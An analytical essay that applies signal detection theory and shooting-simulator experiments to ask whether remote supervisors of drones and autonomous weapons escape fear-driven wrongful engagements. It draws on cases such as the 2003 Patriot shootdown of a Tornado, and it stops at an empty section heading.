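# Whether remote weapon supervisors escape the fear that drives shooting errors

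## The supervisor, the two errors and the argument from distance

A growing number of weapons operate in a different place from the people responsible for them. A *remote supervisor* is a person who approves, monitors or can stop a weapon's engagements from another location. The crew of an armed drone are remote supervisors who may work thousands of miles from the people they watch, though they also fly the aircraft and release its weapons. When software picks the targets, the supervisor's only tasks may be to monitor engagements and stop them if necessary.

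In shooting simulators, people who could get hurt themselves tend to fire at harmless targets more often. A target cannot hurt a supervisor on another continent. Whether this means the supervisor will not share the tendency depends on what kind of mistake the simulators measure, and on what besides fear can cause the same mistake.

Suppose a patrol has stopped on a road to repair a vehicle while an armed drone circles overhead. The drone's software *nominates* a pickup truck driving towards the soldiers, meaning that it selects the truck for attack. The supervisor, at a console in another country, sees the truck from above, with a box drawn round it and a countdown on the screen. The truck may be carrying a bomb or a load of melons, and the drone will fire in eight seconds unless she intervenes.

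### Approval and veto

The designers could instead have built the drone to hold its fire until she pressed a key. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, ranked five levels of human control, from a person who deliberates about a target before starting any attack down to a program that attacks with no human involvement. At the third level, the program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack. At the fourth, the human has only "restricted time to veto". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) kept the scheme with small changes and described the fourth level as a program that selects and engages targets while a human supervises and can abort.

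If the satellite link drops, the screen freezes or the supervisor cannot decide, a weapon that needs her approval does not fire, while one that needs only the absence of a veto does. With enough time and a clear head, she would stop the same trucks under either arrangement. When time runs short, her hesitation risks missing an attacker under approval and killing a farmer under veto.

Human approval can still involve little thought. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote an American delegation to the international expert talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who only reflexively presses a button to approve the machine's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". The main difference between such an operator and an inattentive supervisor with a veto is that the operator has to press a button.

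Under American policy, weapons that fire unless a supervisor vetoes the shot count as autonomous. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the official definition, which covers any system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The definition expressly includes "operator-supervised" systems, which an operator can override. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives the usual shorthand for these, a human "on the loop". Such a weapon does not always fire when its supervisor stays silent, because the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that contains the definition, requires it to break off or request further operator input if it cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended.

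The veto may become the normal arrangement. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg News reviewed the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried the story, reports that the doctrine anticipates a move from the present practice of humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive itself within 90 days, so the official definitions may change, but the supervisor's problem will remain the same.

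### Two ways to be right and two to be wrong

The truck is a threat or it is harmless, and the drone fires or it does not. That makes four outcomes.

| | The drone fires | The drone does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| The truck is a threat | Correct engagement (a "hit") | Missed threat (a "miss") |
| The truck is harmless | Wrongful engagement (a "false alarm") | Correct restraint (a "correct rejection") |

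The names in brackets come from signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s to detect faint signals in noisy channels and psychologists then applied to human judgement. Missed threats include cases where the machine nominated a real attacker and the supervisor vetoed the shot.

The theory simplifies all the evidence an observer has into one number, its strength. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of a person standing in thick fog, wondering whether somebody is approaching. Footsteps, a smell of perfume and a faint outline all contribute to the number. It tends to be higher when someone is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next, so it is sometimes high when nobody is there. In the standard model, the numbers form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, which for the supervisor represent threats and harmless vehicles. Because the curves overlap,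 no rule she could follow would eliminate both errors.

Two quantities then describe her performance. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well she tells threats from non-threats, measured as the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). (In medicine, sensitivity means the proportion of sick patients whom a test detects.) The *criterion* is how strong the evidence must be before she decides in favour of firing, so a low criterion means readiness to fire.

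Researchers calculate both measures from counts of decisions. *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content*, a study that includes a shooting task, gives the usual formulas: d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. H is the share of armed targets at which a person fires, and F is the share of unarmed ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The criterion, c, is zero for a person who leans neither way and negative for one who leans towards firing.

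Invented numbers show why both d′ and the criterion are needed. Suppose one supervisor lets the drone fire at 84 of every 100 real threats and at 16 of every 100 harmless vehicles. Her d′ is about 2 and her criterion is about zero. A second lets it fire at 93 threats and 31 harmless vehicles. His d′ is also about 2, but his criterion is about −0.5, which means he tells threats from harmless vehicles as well as she does but requires less evidence before firing. A third lets it fire at 69 threats and 31 harmless vehicles. His criterion is about zero, but his d′ is only about 1. The second and third supervisors wrongly fire on the same number of harmless vehicles, one because he requires less evidence and the other because he is worse at telling them from threats. The wrongful engagements alone would not show which supervisor had which problem. In real data the two measures can also move together.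 The mass-violence study found them strongly related in its sample, and its analysis of each had to control for the other.

### Where the criterion ought to lie

An observer who can't be certain whether she is seeing a threat still has a best place to set the criterion, which depends on how common threats are and how bad each error is. Suppose she works alone, judges the evidence without a machine's opinion, and incurs no loss from correct decisions. Let W be the loss from a wrongful engagement and M the loss from a missed threat. If she judges the probability of a threat to be q, firing has an expected loss of (1 − q) × W, since firing is wrong only when the truck is harmless. Holding fire has an expected loss of q × M. Firing therefore has the lower expected loss when q/(1 − q) is greater than W/M.

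The probability q mixes what she knew before she looked with what she has just seen. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, separates the two, and the condition becomes:

fire if L > [(1 − p) / p] × [W / M]

Here p is the prior probability that a vehicle is a threat, before she has looked at it. It equals the share of vehicles in such a situation that turn out to be threats, so (1 − p)/p is the odds that a vehicle is harmless. W/M is the *cost ratio*. L is the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which is the probability that a threat would look like this divided by the probability that a harmless vehicle would. An L of 3 means that a threat is three times as likely as a harmless vehicle to look like this. Landy derives a more general form, in which correct decisions also have values and each cost becomes the difference between the value of being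 right and the value of being wrong.

Suppose one truck in five on this road is a threat, so the odds that a truck is harmless are 4 to 1. If a missed threat is twice as bad as a wrongful engagement, the threshold is 4 × ½ = 2, and the observer should fire only when the evidence favours a threat by more than two to one. If the patrol is larger and more exposed, so that a missed threat is eight times as bad as a wrongful engagement, the threshold falls to ½, and she should fire even on some evidence that mildly favours a farmer. For an observer with a d′ of 2, this change raises the share of harmless trucks she fires on from about 9 to about 26 in 100. She is no more afraid than before, but because a missed threat is now worse, the best available rule accepts more wrongful engagements in exchange for fewer missed threats.

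In many real settings, the odds and the consequences of error favor opposite criteria. Landy's example is the airport baggage screener. Bombs are very rare, which favors a high criterion, but missing one is a disaster, which favors a low one. He adds that people seem ill-equipped to find the best criterion when one state of the world is much more common than the other. A supervisor watching a road full of farm traffic for the occasional bomber has the same problem, except that her false alarms kill people. She also has a nomination, which is evidence that changes the odds, so the rule for a veto needs more terms than the rule for a lone observer.

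A low criterion is therefore an error only if it lies below what the true odds and costs justify. Each wrongful engagement is still a mistake, and no argument about thresholds makes it better for the people in the truck. But the number of such mistakes doesn't show whether a supervisor is following a good rule, since even the best available rule can produce many and a bad one few. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, describe an experiment without weapons that illustrates this. Volunteers had to tell a high tone from a low one, and a correct "high" earned four times as much as a correct "low". The best criterion was −0.4, which favoured answering "high". Volunteers without symptoms averaged −0.13, and those with anxiety or low mood averaged 0.05. The group with symptoms came closer to treating the two answers alike, and was therefore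 further from the optimum. Judging tones for small rewards is very different from deciding whether to bomb a truck, but in both cases, counting how often people lean one way cannot establish that they lean too far.

### The argument

The inference from the simulators to the supervisor can now be put in steps.

1. In simulators, self-threat (the prospect of bodily harm to the person who makes the shooting decision) makes people readier to fire.
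2. Remote supervisors face no self-threat.
3. Nothing else in their position has the same effect.
4. So remote supervisors escape the error.

Writers on drones come close to the argument from distance without setting it out in full. *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare*, an E-International Relations chapter that draws on interviews with 31 American Reaper crew members and support staff, assumes that a pilot seven thousand miles from the enemy is at no risk of being killed. One pilot, Lt Clifton, said it is "a lot easier to stay calm" in a ground control station than in a fighter jet. The chapter also cites a study by Joseph Campo, a US Air Force colonel, who asked Predator and Reaper crews about times they had stepped in to stop or delay a strike. Of more than a hundred interviewees, 22 described one, and all 22 believed that doing as directed would almost certainly have led to civilian casualties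 or collateral damage.

These accounts are good evidence that remote crews can refuse a shot. They cannot be used to locate anyone's criterion, because Campo asked about strikes that crews had stopped or delayed, and locating a criterion requires data from the other three boxes of the table as well. It is also unclear whether distance explains the restraint, since one of the crews in the chapter was aboard its aircraft. From 15,000 feet, that crew held up a strike on two figures who seemed to be burying a bomb under a road but turned out to be children pulling sticks from a culvert.

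Premise 1 would be false if self-threat did not change the criterion and the extra wrongful engagements came from poorer sensitivity, as with the third supervisor above. It would be more clearly false if fear made people less ready to shoot. Harman, Zhang and Greening (2019), in *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making*, cite an experiment in which people under threat of electric shock were better at withholding a response when the signal called for none. Pressing keys differs from shooting at people, but the same result in a shooting task would count directly against the premise.

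Whether premise 2 holds depends on where the supervisor works. A remote supervisor, by definition, only has to be somewhere other than where the weapon acts, so she could be in a trench two miles back. If some supervisors work within reach of enemy fire and know it, the premise is false as a general claim, though it could still hold for supervisors at home.

Premise 3 is a universal negative, so a single feature of the remote post that lowers the criterion as self-threat does would refute it. The soldiers beside the broken-down vehicle, the rules the supervisor works under and the officers who give her orders are all obvious candidates. The philosopher Rob Sparrow, whom the E-International Relations chapter quotes in order to disagree, suggested that safety makes remote operators more likely to follow orders from others. If the order is to fire, that obedience could have the same effect as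 fear. Clifton, however, recalled three strikes he considered lawful on which he voiced his doubts and the controller on the ground agreed to wait.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is only about the criterion. A supervisor with a perfectly placed criterion but a poor picture of the scene will still fire on farmers. Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the coalition forces in Afghanistan, warned that people watching a flat screen think they know what is going on when they don't. Step 4 also calls readiness to fire an error, which the premises don't establish. Someone would have to show that the frightened people in the simulators fired on weaker evidence than was justified by the odds of a threat and the harm each kind of mistake could do, including injury to themselves if they missed a threat.

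## Whether fear or the price of missing drives simulator errors

Premise 1 rests on experiments in which the person holding the gun could be subjected to pain. In many of them, the pain was also the penalty for failing to shoot an armed opponent in time, so any extra shots at harmless people have two possible explanations. The fear explanation is that fright made participants quicker to see a threat or to pull the trigger. The penalty explanation is that they noticed hesitation hurt and fired on weaker evidence, as a calm lone observer should when the penalty for missing a threat rises and the penalty for a wrongful engagement does not.

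A supervisor in another country escapes the cause of the errors if it was fear for one's own body, but she may not if it was the consequences of missing a threat. Missing one can still be bad for her when she is in no physical danger, for example if the patrol beside the broken-down vehicle is hurt.

### Pain for missing, none for a wrongful shot

Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012), in *Shoot or don't shoot?*, showed 36 police officers video of suspects who suddenly appeared and either fired a gun or surrendered without one. Each officer took the test once with a "shootback" cannon that could fire small plastic bullets at them, and once with the cannon off. With the cannon on, the officers were more inclined to shoot and fired more often at surrendering suspects.

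*The Anxiety Bias*, a summary of the paper in the newsletter Tactical Science, reports that the officers had served for almost 15 years on average. They stood five metres from life-size figures and saw 48 suspects in each condition. The cannon pointed at the officers' legs and fired only on trials with an armed suspect, hitting each officer five to seven times. Shots at surrendering suspects rose from about 12% to about 18%. These percentages come from the summary alone, since the paper's abstract gives only the direction of the change.

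The officers reported more anxiety and had faster heart rates with the cannon on, so they were at least somewhat afraid. But they suffered nothing for shooting a surrendering man, and only when they faced an armed man might a pellet hit them in the leg.

The explanation depends largely on whether a fast shot stopped the pellet, which is unclear from the abstract and the summary. Five to seven hits would be few if roughly half of the 48 suspects were armed. The officers may often have shot in time to stop the cannon, or it may have missed or fired on only some of the armed trials. If a fast shot stopped it, the officers had a clear incentive to fire early. If the cannon fired regardless, shooting early gained them nothing, and fear is the better explanation unless they believed that it helped.

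Officers act as if speed protects them. In the pilot study *Effects of anxiety on handgun shooting behavior of police officers*, seven officers faced an opponent who occasionally shot back with coloured soap cartridges. They moved faster and made themselves smaller to reduce the chance of being hit. Even a calm person would have good reason to hurry and crouch when being shot at.

A modest increase in how bad it was to miss a threat would have been enough to produce the result. Suppose half of all suspects are armed, and an unbiased observer who considers the two errors equally bad fires at 12% of harmless suspects, which implies a d′ of about 2.35. If a missed threat then becomes about 1.8 times as bad as a wrongful shot, the best decision rule has him fire at 18% of harmless suspects. A stinging pellet could plausibly make that much difference in a game where nobody else gets hurt.

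The other measurements fit either account. With the cannon on, the officers took 467 milliseconds to shoot an armed suspect, down from 493. With the cannon on or off, they shot surrendering suspects about 100 milliseconds sooner than they made their correct shots, which suggests that they had not waited to see a gun. Many officers said that when the cannon was on, the first sight of a suspect often triggered a shot. Eye trackers worn by twenty of them showed little change in where they looked or for how long, which is good evidence that they had not simply stopped looking. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues concluded that anxious officers relied more on their expectations of threat and less on what they could see. But a calm officer who had decided that waiting was too risky would also look in the same places, shoot faster and make more mistakes.

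It is also unclear how much of the change was in the criterion. If, for illustration, the officers shot 97% of the armed suspects in both conditions, a rise in wrongful shots from 12% to 18% would lower the criterion from about −0.35 to −0.48 and d′ from about 3.1 to 2.8. Hurrying tends to lower both, because someone who fires before seeing clearly is requiring less evidence and also has less to go on. *The Impact of Acute Stress Physiology on Skilled Motor Performance*, a review of research on police under stress, counts faster reactions, poorer aim and shots at unarmed targets together as a deterioration of skill. If speed protected the officers, though, some of that deterioration was a reasonable trade of accuracy for speed.

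### Shocks for both errors

A fairer test would punish wrongful shots too. *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight* (Hashemi, Gladwin and colleagues, 2019) came close to this with 22 civilians and 54 recruits from the Dutch police academy. The participants lay in a brain scanner and fired by pressing a button. One of two men appeared on a screen and, after half a second to six and a half seconds, drew either a gun or a mobile phone. If he drew a gun and the participant was too slow, the man shot the participant. If the participant fired too early, or fired at a phone, a policeman standing behind the man shot the participant. All of these errors also brought an electric shock, set to be unpleasant but not painful, when one of the two men was on the screen, but never when the other was.

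When shocks were possible, both groups fired faster and did better against opponents with a gun. Only the recruits showed a reliable increase in wrongful shots at opponents with a phone. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect among the civilians, since there were only 22 of them, and Hashemi and colleagues did not compare the two groups directly.

The shocks for both errors are a problem for the view that the loss from missing drives the errors. About half the trials ended with a phone, so the odds of a threat were even and the best criterion depended only on the ratio of losses, W/M. If a shock adds the same loss, s, to each error, the ratio becomes (W + s)/(M + s). If the two errors were equally bad to begin with, the ratio stays at 1 however much the shock hurts. A calm participant would try harder to avoid both errors but would have no reason to lean further towards firing.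 The recruits did lean further, which fear would explain.

How much recruits mind each error can still explain their behaviour if they did not mind both equally to begin with. Suppose a recruit minded shooting an unarmed man four times as much as losing a simulated duel, so that W was 4 and M was 1. A shock that adds 5 to both lowers the ratio from 4 to 9/6, or 1.5. Both errors are now worse, but the relative difference between them is smaller, so the best criterion falls. Police recruits may well care more than civilians about shooting a man with a phone, which would also fit the difference between the groups, but this is speculation.

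The deadline is a more serious difficulty. A slow shot counted as an error, and slow shots were very hard to avoid because the program kept adjusting the time limit to the participant's typical speed so that he would be shot about half the time. Each recruit had roughly 35 armed trials with each man, and only about 17 remained for analysis after the researchers excluded errors. A participant could avoid every shock on the phone trials by doing nothing, but on the gun trials he was shocked about half the time even if he recognised the gun and pressed the button. Most of the shocks must therefore have come from the gun trials, and the obvious way to reduce them was to fire sooner, even if that meant occasionally shooting at a phone.

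The same deadline applied with the man who brought no shocks, but the only consequence of missing it was the sight of being shot, so a participant who disliked shooting people with phones could wait. Punishing both errors equally therefore did not make them equally easy to avoid. The same hurry may partly explain the better results against the gun, since a correct shot that came too late was a failure.

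The bodily measurements give the fear account only partial support. Participants' hearts slowed while they waited for the man to draw, and the recruits' hearts slowed more when he was the one who brought shocks. The recruits also did the task standing on a balance platform, where they swayed less under threat. Both are signs of freezing, the stillness that many animals show before they fight or flee. The periaqueductal gray is a midbrain region involved in freezing, and in both groups, people with more activity there under threat made correct shots faster. But this activity did not predict errors, which included wrongful shots and misses. If fear caused the recruits' extra wrongful shots, one might expect those who responded most strongly to make more errors. Still, comparing individuals is a weak test in samples of this size, and freezing is only one part of fear.

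Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, also punished both errors, but not slowness. Their participants were 79 male soldiers, each holding a rifle in a virtual-reality room. They had to shoot an approaching figure if he wore enemy camouflage and let him pass if he wore their own side's. The researchers had blended some of the patterns so that the two sides looked alike. In one session, a belt round the soldier's torso shocked him whenever he missed an enemy or shot a friend, while in the other it only vibrated.

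Under threat of shock, the soldiers correctly shot enemies from further away, and their average confidence fell from 3.8 to 3.3 on a five-point scale. Neither their sensitivity nor their criterion changed reliably. When the patterns were clear, they shot 12% of friends with the threat and 11% without it. When the patterns were blended, they shot 27% and 29%.

The soldiers do not seem to have been very frightened, so this is weaker evidence against premise 1 than it looks. On an anxiety scale that runs from 20 to 80, they averaged 33 after the session with shocks and 32 after the one with vibrations, both in the range for little or no anxiety. Levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, did not differ either. The only sign of arousal was a faster heartbeat during the shooting task, about 90 beats a minute with shocks and 83 with vibrations, among the 52 soldiers whose monitors worked. Cantelon and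 colleagues suggest that the shocks were less stressful because they followed errors, so the soldiers could often predict them.

The account based on the consequences of missing also predicts no change here if the soldiers initially minded both errors equally, because each error brought the same shock. The result therefore doesn't show which account is right. It is also imprecise, because each soldier faced only 15 figures in a session. If about half were friends, a single wrongful shot raised his rate of shooting friends by about 13 percentage points.

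The vibrating belt removed one flaw in earlier work, because the soldiers learned of their mistakes in both sessions. Cantelon and colleagues point out that earlier experiments found a lower criterion and more wrongful shots under threat of shock, but that at least some of them compared shocks with no feedback at all. A person who gets a shock learns that he has just made a mistake, which could change how he shoots even if the shock did not frighten him.

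A poor view did lower the soldiers' criterion. With blended patterns they leaned towards shooting and shot more than twice as many friends, with or without shocks. Fear isn't needed to explain this. When friends and enemies are equally likely, the best criterion is ln(r)/d′, where r is how bad shooting a friend is relative to missing an enemy. An observer who thinks missing an enemy is twice as bad should have a criterion of about −0.35 if her d′ is 2 and about −0.69 if it is only 1, so she should lean further towards firing when she sees less well. The shocks gave the soldiers no reason to treat missing an enemy as the worse error, but their training may have given them one.

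### Fear with no price attached

If the shocks don't depend on what people do, a change in their behaviour can't be a response to the penalty for missing. Robinson, Krimsky and Grillon (2013), in *The impact of induced anxiety on response inhibition*, ran such an experiment with 22 healthy volunteers, who had to press the space bar when they saw an equals sign but not when they saw the letter O. Roughly nine symbols in ten were equals signs, so pressing became a habit. In some blocks of trials the volunteers knew a shock could come at any time, whatever they did, and in others they knew they were safe. They received only two shocks in about 15 minutes.

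The threat did frighten them. Their anxiety ratings rose from 2 to 5 on a ten-point scale, and they blinked about twice as hard at sudden noises. But they wrongly pressed on only 21% of the Os under threat, compared with 30% when they were safe, and they were no slower or less accurate with the equals signs. *Clinical anxiety promotes excessive response inhibition* reports the same pattern in 82 adults, half of whom had an anxiety disorder. Both groups pressed wrongly less often under threat of shock. Those with a disorder also failed more often to press when they should have, whether or not they were under threat.

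If shooting worked the same way, fear alone would make people less ready to fire, and premise 1 would be true only because the simulators punish hesitation. But Robinson and colleagues distinguish their result from those of experiments with threatening signals, such as unpleasant faces or cues that people have learned to associate with shocks, which made people worse at holding back. They suggest that an anxious person does well to restrain idle habits and give more attention to anything that looks dangerous. The experiments with threatening signals are probably the closer comparison to shooting, because a man reaching into his jacket may be dangerous and an equals sign is not. The equals-sign result does show that fear has no general tendency to make people press buttons.

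Training might reduce fear without changing the penalty for errors, which would be another way to separate their effects. Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021), in *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, followed trainees on a military close-combat course who fired non-lethal but painful ammunition at one another. Trainees took an average of 69 hits each in the central exercise. Afterwards, they were less likely to fire on an unarmed person in a realistic test. This improvement fits both explanations. The trainees may have become less afraid, but they may also have become better at the task, or learned that a hit is bearable, which would make missing matter less to them.

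### Shots fired and shots spoken

A remote supervisor usually gives an order or presses a key instead of firing a gun herself, and one experiment suggests that this could matter. In *Effects of threat on police officers’ shooting behavior* (2012), a suspect came towards police officers with either a plastic or an electrical knife. The officers either fired at him or only said when they would fire. The electrical knife generally made them more anxious. It also made them fire earlier, but not speak earlier. It did not change their estimates of his distance, which were too short with either knife.

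People who speak their decisions may still be affected by threat. One reason to think so is that the participants in the brain scanner only pressed a button, and the threat of shock still made them faster. So fear or the penalty for missing can affect even a very small movement, as long as the movement has consequences. A supervisor's keypress has consequences too, so we can't assume it is free of these effects just because the movement is small.

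The officers may have spoken no earlier because speaking did not help them. A shot could stop the man with the electrical knife, but if saying "shoot" could not, saying it sooner would not have spared anyone a shock. The officers would then have hurried only when hurrying helped, which fits the view that the consequences of missing drive the errors. Alternatively, a spoken answer may give people enough detachment to report a judgement without acting on their fear. A supervisor who says "cleared to fire" releases a real weapon, so on the first explanation she is like the officers who fired, except that the shot does not protect her own body. On the second, she is like the officers who spoke.

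The experiment also could not test whether officers would shoot a harmless person by mistake, because the suspect carried a knife in every condition. It measured when they shot an attacker.

In all of these shooting tasks, people had to act to fire and could hold fire by doing nothing. The same is true of a supervisor whose approval the weapon needs, but a supervisor with a veto must act to prevent the shot. If frightened, she might stop more shots if threat mainly makes people quicker to act, but would stop fewer if it mainly makes them readier to see an attacker. Simulator results cannot separate these effects, because both lead people to shoot.

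### An experiment that would tell them apart

To separate the effect of fear from the effect of penalizing missed threats, an experiment would have to independently vary the type of penalty and the error that brings it. Participants would see equal numbers of armed and unarmed people and decide whether to shoot. Some participants would receive a shock as the penalty and others a fine. Beforehand, the researchers would find out how much each participant would pay to avoid a shock and set the fines to match, so that the two penalties were equally unwelcome. They would then tie the penalty to missed threats alone, to wrongful shots alone, to both errors, or to neither, with penalties arriving at random in the last case. Participants would know which arrangement applied.

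If only the size of the penalty matters, shocks and fines of equal value will produce the same criterion for firing in every arrangement. If fear also makes people more willing to fire, the criterion will be lower with shocks than with fines.

| The penalty follows | With fines, compared with no penalty | With shocks, if fear lowers the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Missed threats only | Readier to fire | Readier still |
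| Wrongful shots only | Less ready to fire | Less ready, but by a smaller amount |
| Both errors equally | Little or no change | Readier to fire |
| Neither error (random penalties) | No change | Readier to fire |

The predictions for both errors assume that, before any penalty, participants mind the two errors about equally. Random shocks could also have the opposite effect. If people behaved as they did with the equals signs, fear would make them hold their fire.

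The arrangement that penalises only wrongful shots is the most informative, but none of the shooting experiments above included it. In that arrangement a calm person fires less, while someone whom fear makes trigger-happy still fires too readily, even though each mistake brings the pain he fears. An intermediate possibility is that fear makes the feared outcome seem worse than it did when the participant put a price on it. He would then overreact to whichever error brought the shock, firing more than someone facing a fine if missed threats were penalised and less if wrongful shots were. Fear would still affect shooting in that case, but the direction of the effect would depend on which error people had reason to fear.

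The design should avoid the problems of the earlier experiments. It should not have a deadline that penalizes only slow shots. Participants should press one key to fire and another to hold fire, so that both responses require an action. The researchers should use self-reports and startle responses to check that the shocks frighten participants, and should run enough trials to estimate d′ and the criterion for each person. Adding a partner who takes the shock in the participant's place would extend the design to danger to other people, which separate laboratory work has examined.

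To learn how threat affects supervisors, the researchers would need one more comparison. Half the participants would press a key to fire, as in the existing simulators. The others would watch a computer prepare to fire and press a key to stop it. If threat increased wrongful shots in the first group and reduced them in the second, it would be making people quicker to act. If threat increased them in both groups, it would be making people more inclined to treat a stranger as an attacker, and a supervisor's veto would not protect the stranger from that bias.

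## Which remote operators are safe, and whether safety has meant fewer wrongful strikes

Distance from a target often does not keep an operator out of danger, so it does not establish Premise 2, that remote supervisors face no self-threat. A missile crew may fire at an aircraft 25 kilometres away because they think it is a missile about to hit them. A drone pilot may work on a base within range of enemy rockets while she watches a truck that could not hurt anyone there.

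The source of the danger also matters. Only armed suspects could hurt the police officers who faced the shootback cannon, whereas shocks came at random in the experiment with equals signs. Remote posts can resemble either experiment. An operator in danger from the object she is judging has self-defense as a reason to fire. An operator on a shelled base who is judging a truck a hundred miles away lacks that reason, because destroying the truck will not stop the shelling.

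### Whom the enemy can reach

The argument from distance best fits American drone crews on home bases. In *Martial and moral courage in tele-operated warfare*, Sparrow (2015) judged their risk of injury from the enemy to be extremely low, and arguably lower than that of ordinary Americans, because their bases are heavily guarded and enemies who managed to attack the United States had usually chosen civilian targets. But he noted that the crews are safe partly because the enemies they have fought so far were weak. A well-armed state would probably fire cruise missiles at the bases, and janitors as well as pilots would then need courage to report for duty.

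Even in the American force, many people work closer to the fighting. Jeangène Vilmer (2021), in *Not so remote drone warfare*, cites a count of 210 people needed to keep four Reaper drones flying around the clock, 61 of whom work near the zone of operations. Those 61 include pilots who handle take-off and landing over a direct radio link. The US Army flies its own Gray Eagle drones from inside the war zone, for instance in Iraq.

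France tested flying its drones from home in 2014 and decided against it. French crews had worked at Bagram air base in Afghanistan from 2009 to 2012 and at Niamey in Niger from 2013. Rockets, small attack drones or ballistic missiles could hit such bases, as Iran showed when it fired missiles at the Ayn al-Asad base in Iraq in January 2020. But the head of the French squadron told Jeangène Vilmer that his crews were in the same situation as three quarters of the French personnel in the Sahel, many of whom did not go out into the field. The crews at Niamey did face some threat to themselves, but firing on a pickup in Mali would not have protected their quarters from a rocket.

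Comparing French crews with American ones would probably teach us little about fear. The French put a pilot, a sensor operator, an intelligence officer and an image analyst in one cockpit, while the Americans spread the same jobs over three places. One French officer said that when a colleague starts treating the work as a video game, someone else reminds him that there are women and children on the screen. The French crews also talked to local people and learned how families there lived, which helped them recognise suspicious activity. If French crews killed fewer civilians than American crews, any of these differences could be the reason. Some French crew members consider their system more humane, but their opinion doesn't show how many wrongful strikes occurred.

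Large drones with satellite links make up only a small share of those used in war. Most drones depend on short-range radio, so their operators have to be on the battlefield. The Raven, which Jeangène Vilmer called the most widely adopted drone in the world, has a range of about ten kilometres.

The war in Ukraine has made exposed drone pilots common. Ukrainian pilots often fly small attack drones from cellars and dugouts a few miles behind the front, and Russian forces hunt them with drones and artillery. A hunted pilot has good reason to be afraid, but shooting the man on her screen usually doesn't make her safe, because he is not the one hunting her. Her fear might hurry her into firing so that she can move, or keep her from flying at all. She resembles the police officer facing the cannon only when her target is a mortar or drone team that is looking for her.

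### The Tornado that looked like a missile

Air-defence crews supervise missiles that act miles away, but the object on their radar may be on its way to attack them. On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait as it returned from a mission in Iraq, killing both men aboard. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent towards its base. A symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was heading straight for them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired after getting no reply to the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer.

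The computer had already misidentified the aircraft. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types worldwide, not only those Iraq was known to have. A descending Tornado that did not answer the query met those criteria. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered, had a fault that its crew did not know about, probably a power failure. The battery had not loaded a second set of codes that all coalition aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew depended on a radio relay through another battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

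The Patriot crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but did not focus on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and that the battery had successfully engaged a real ballistic missile the day before.

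*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed.

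"Perceived self-defence" describes what the crew believed, not how frightened they were, and a calm crew might have fired too. If they thought destroying a friendly aircraft was three times as bad as letting a missile hit them, they should still have fired once they were more than 75% sure that the symbol showed a real missile. They could easily have been that sure, because they had learned to trust the system and the aircraft had not answered. Their error would then have come from overestimating that probability, not from fear lowering their criterion for firing.

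The apparent threat to the operators did matter in another way, because it limited how long they could wait. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but it could have killed the operators if the missile had been real. Moving them to another continent would have removed that danger, but it would not have changed the computer's criteria, loaded the missing codes or repaired the transponder. If other soldiers had stayed beside the radar, the operators would still have had only a minute to protect them.

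Warship crews can face a similar decision. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking ships with missiles and drones. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser was a possible target, so its crew were at risk, as the Patriot crew had been. But that alone doesn't show whether they fired because they feared for themselves or because they had wrong information about what was in the air.

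The posts differ both in how exposed the operator is and in whether firing protects her.

| Post | Can the enemy reach the operator? | Would destroying the object on the screen make her safer? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone crew in the United States | Hardly, in the wars so far | No |
| French drone crew in the Sahel | Yes, by attacking the base | Almost never |
| Ukrainian drone pilot near the front | Yes, and the enemy searches for her | Sometimes, if the target is hunting her |
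| Air-defence crew | Yes | Yes, if the object really is a missile aimed at them |

Premise 2 is therefore close to true for American crews at home but false as a general claim. How much this matters depends on what caused the errors in the simulators. If the penalty for missing a threat caused them, similar errors should appear most clearly among air-defence crews, who could die if they hold their fire. If fear alone was enough to cause them, crews at Niamey or in a Ukrainian cellar could also make them, although the equals-sign experiment suggests that danger unrelated to the decision might make people fire less.

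### The case for judges with nothing to fear

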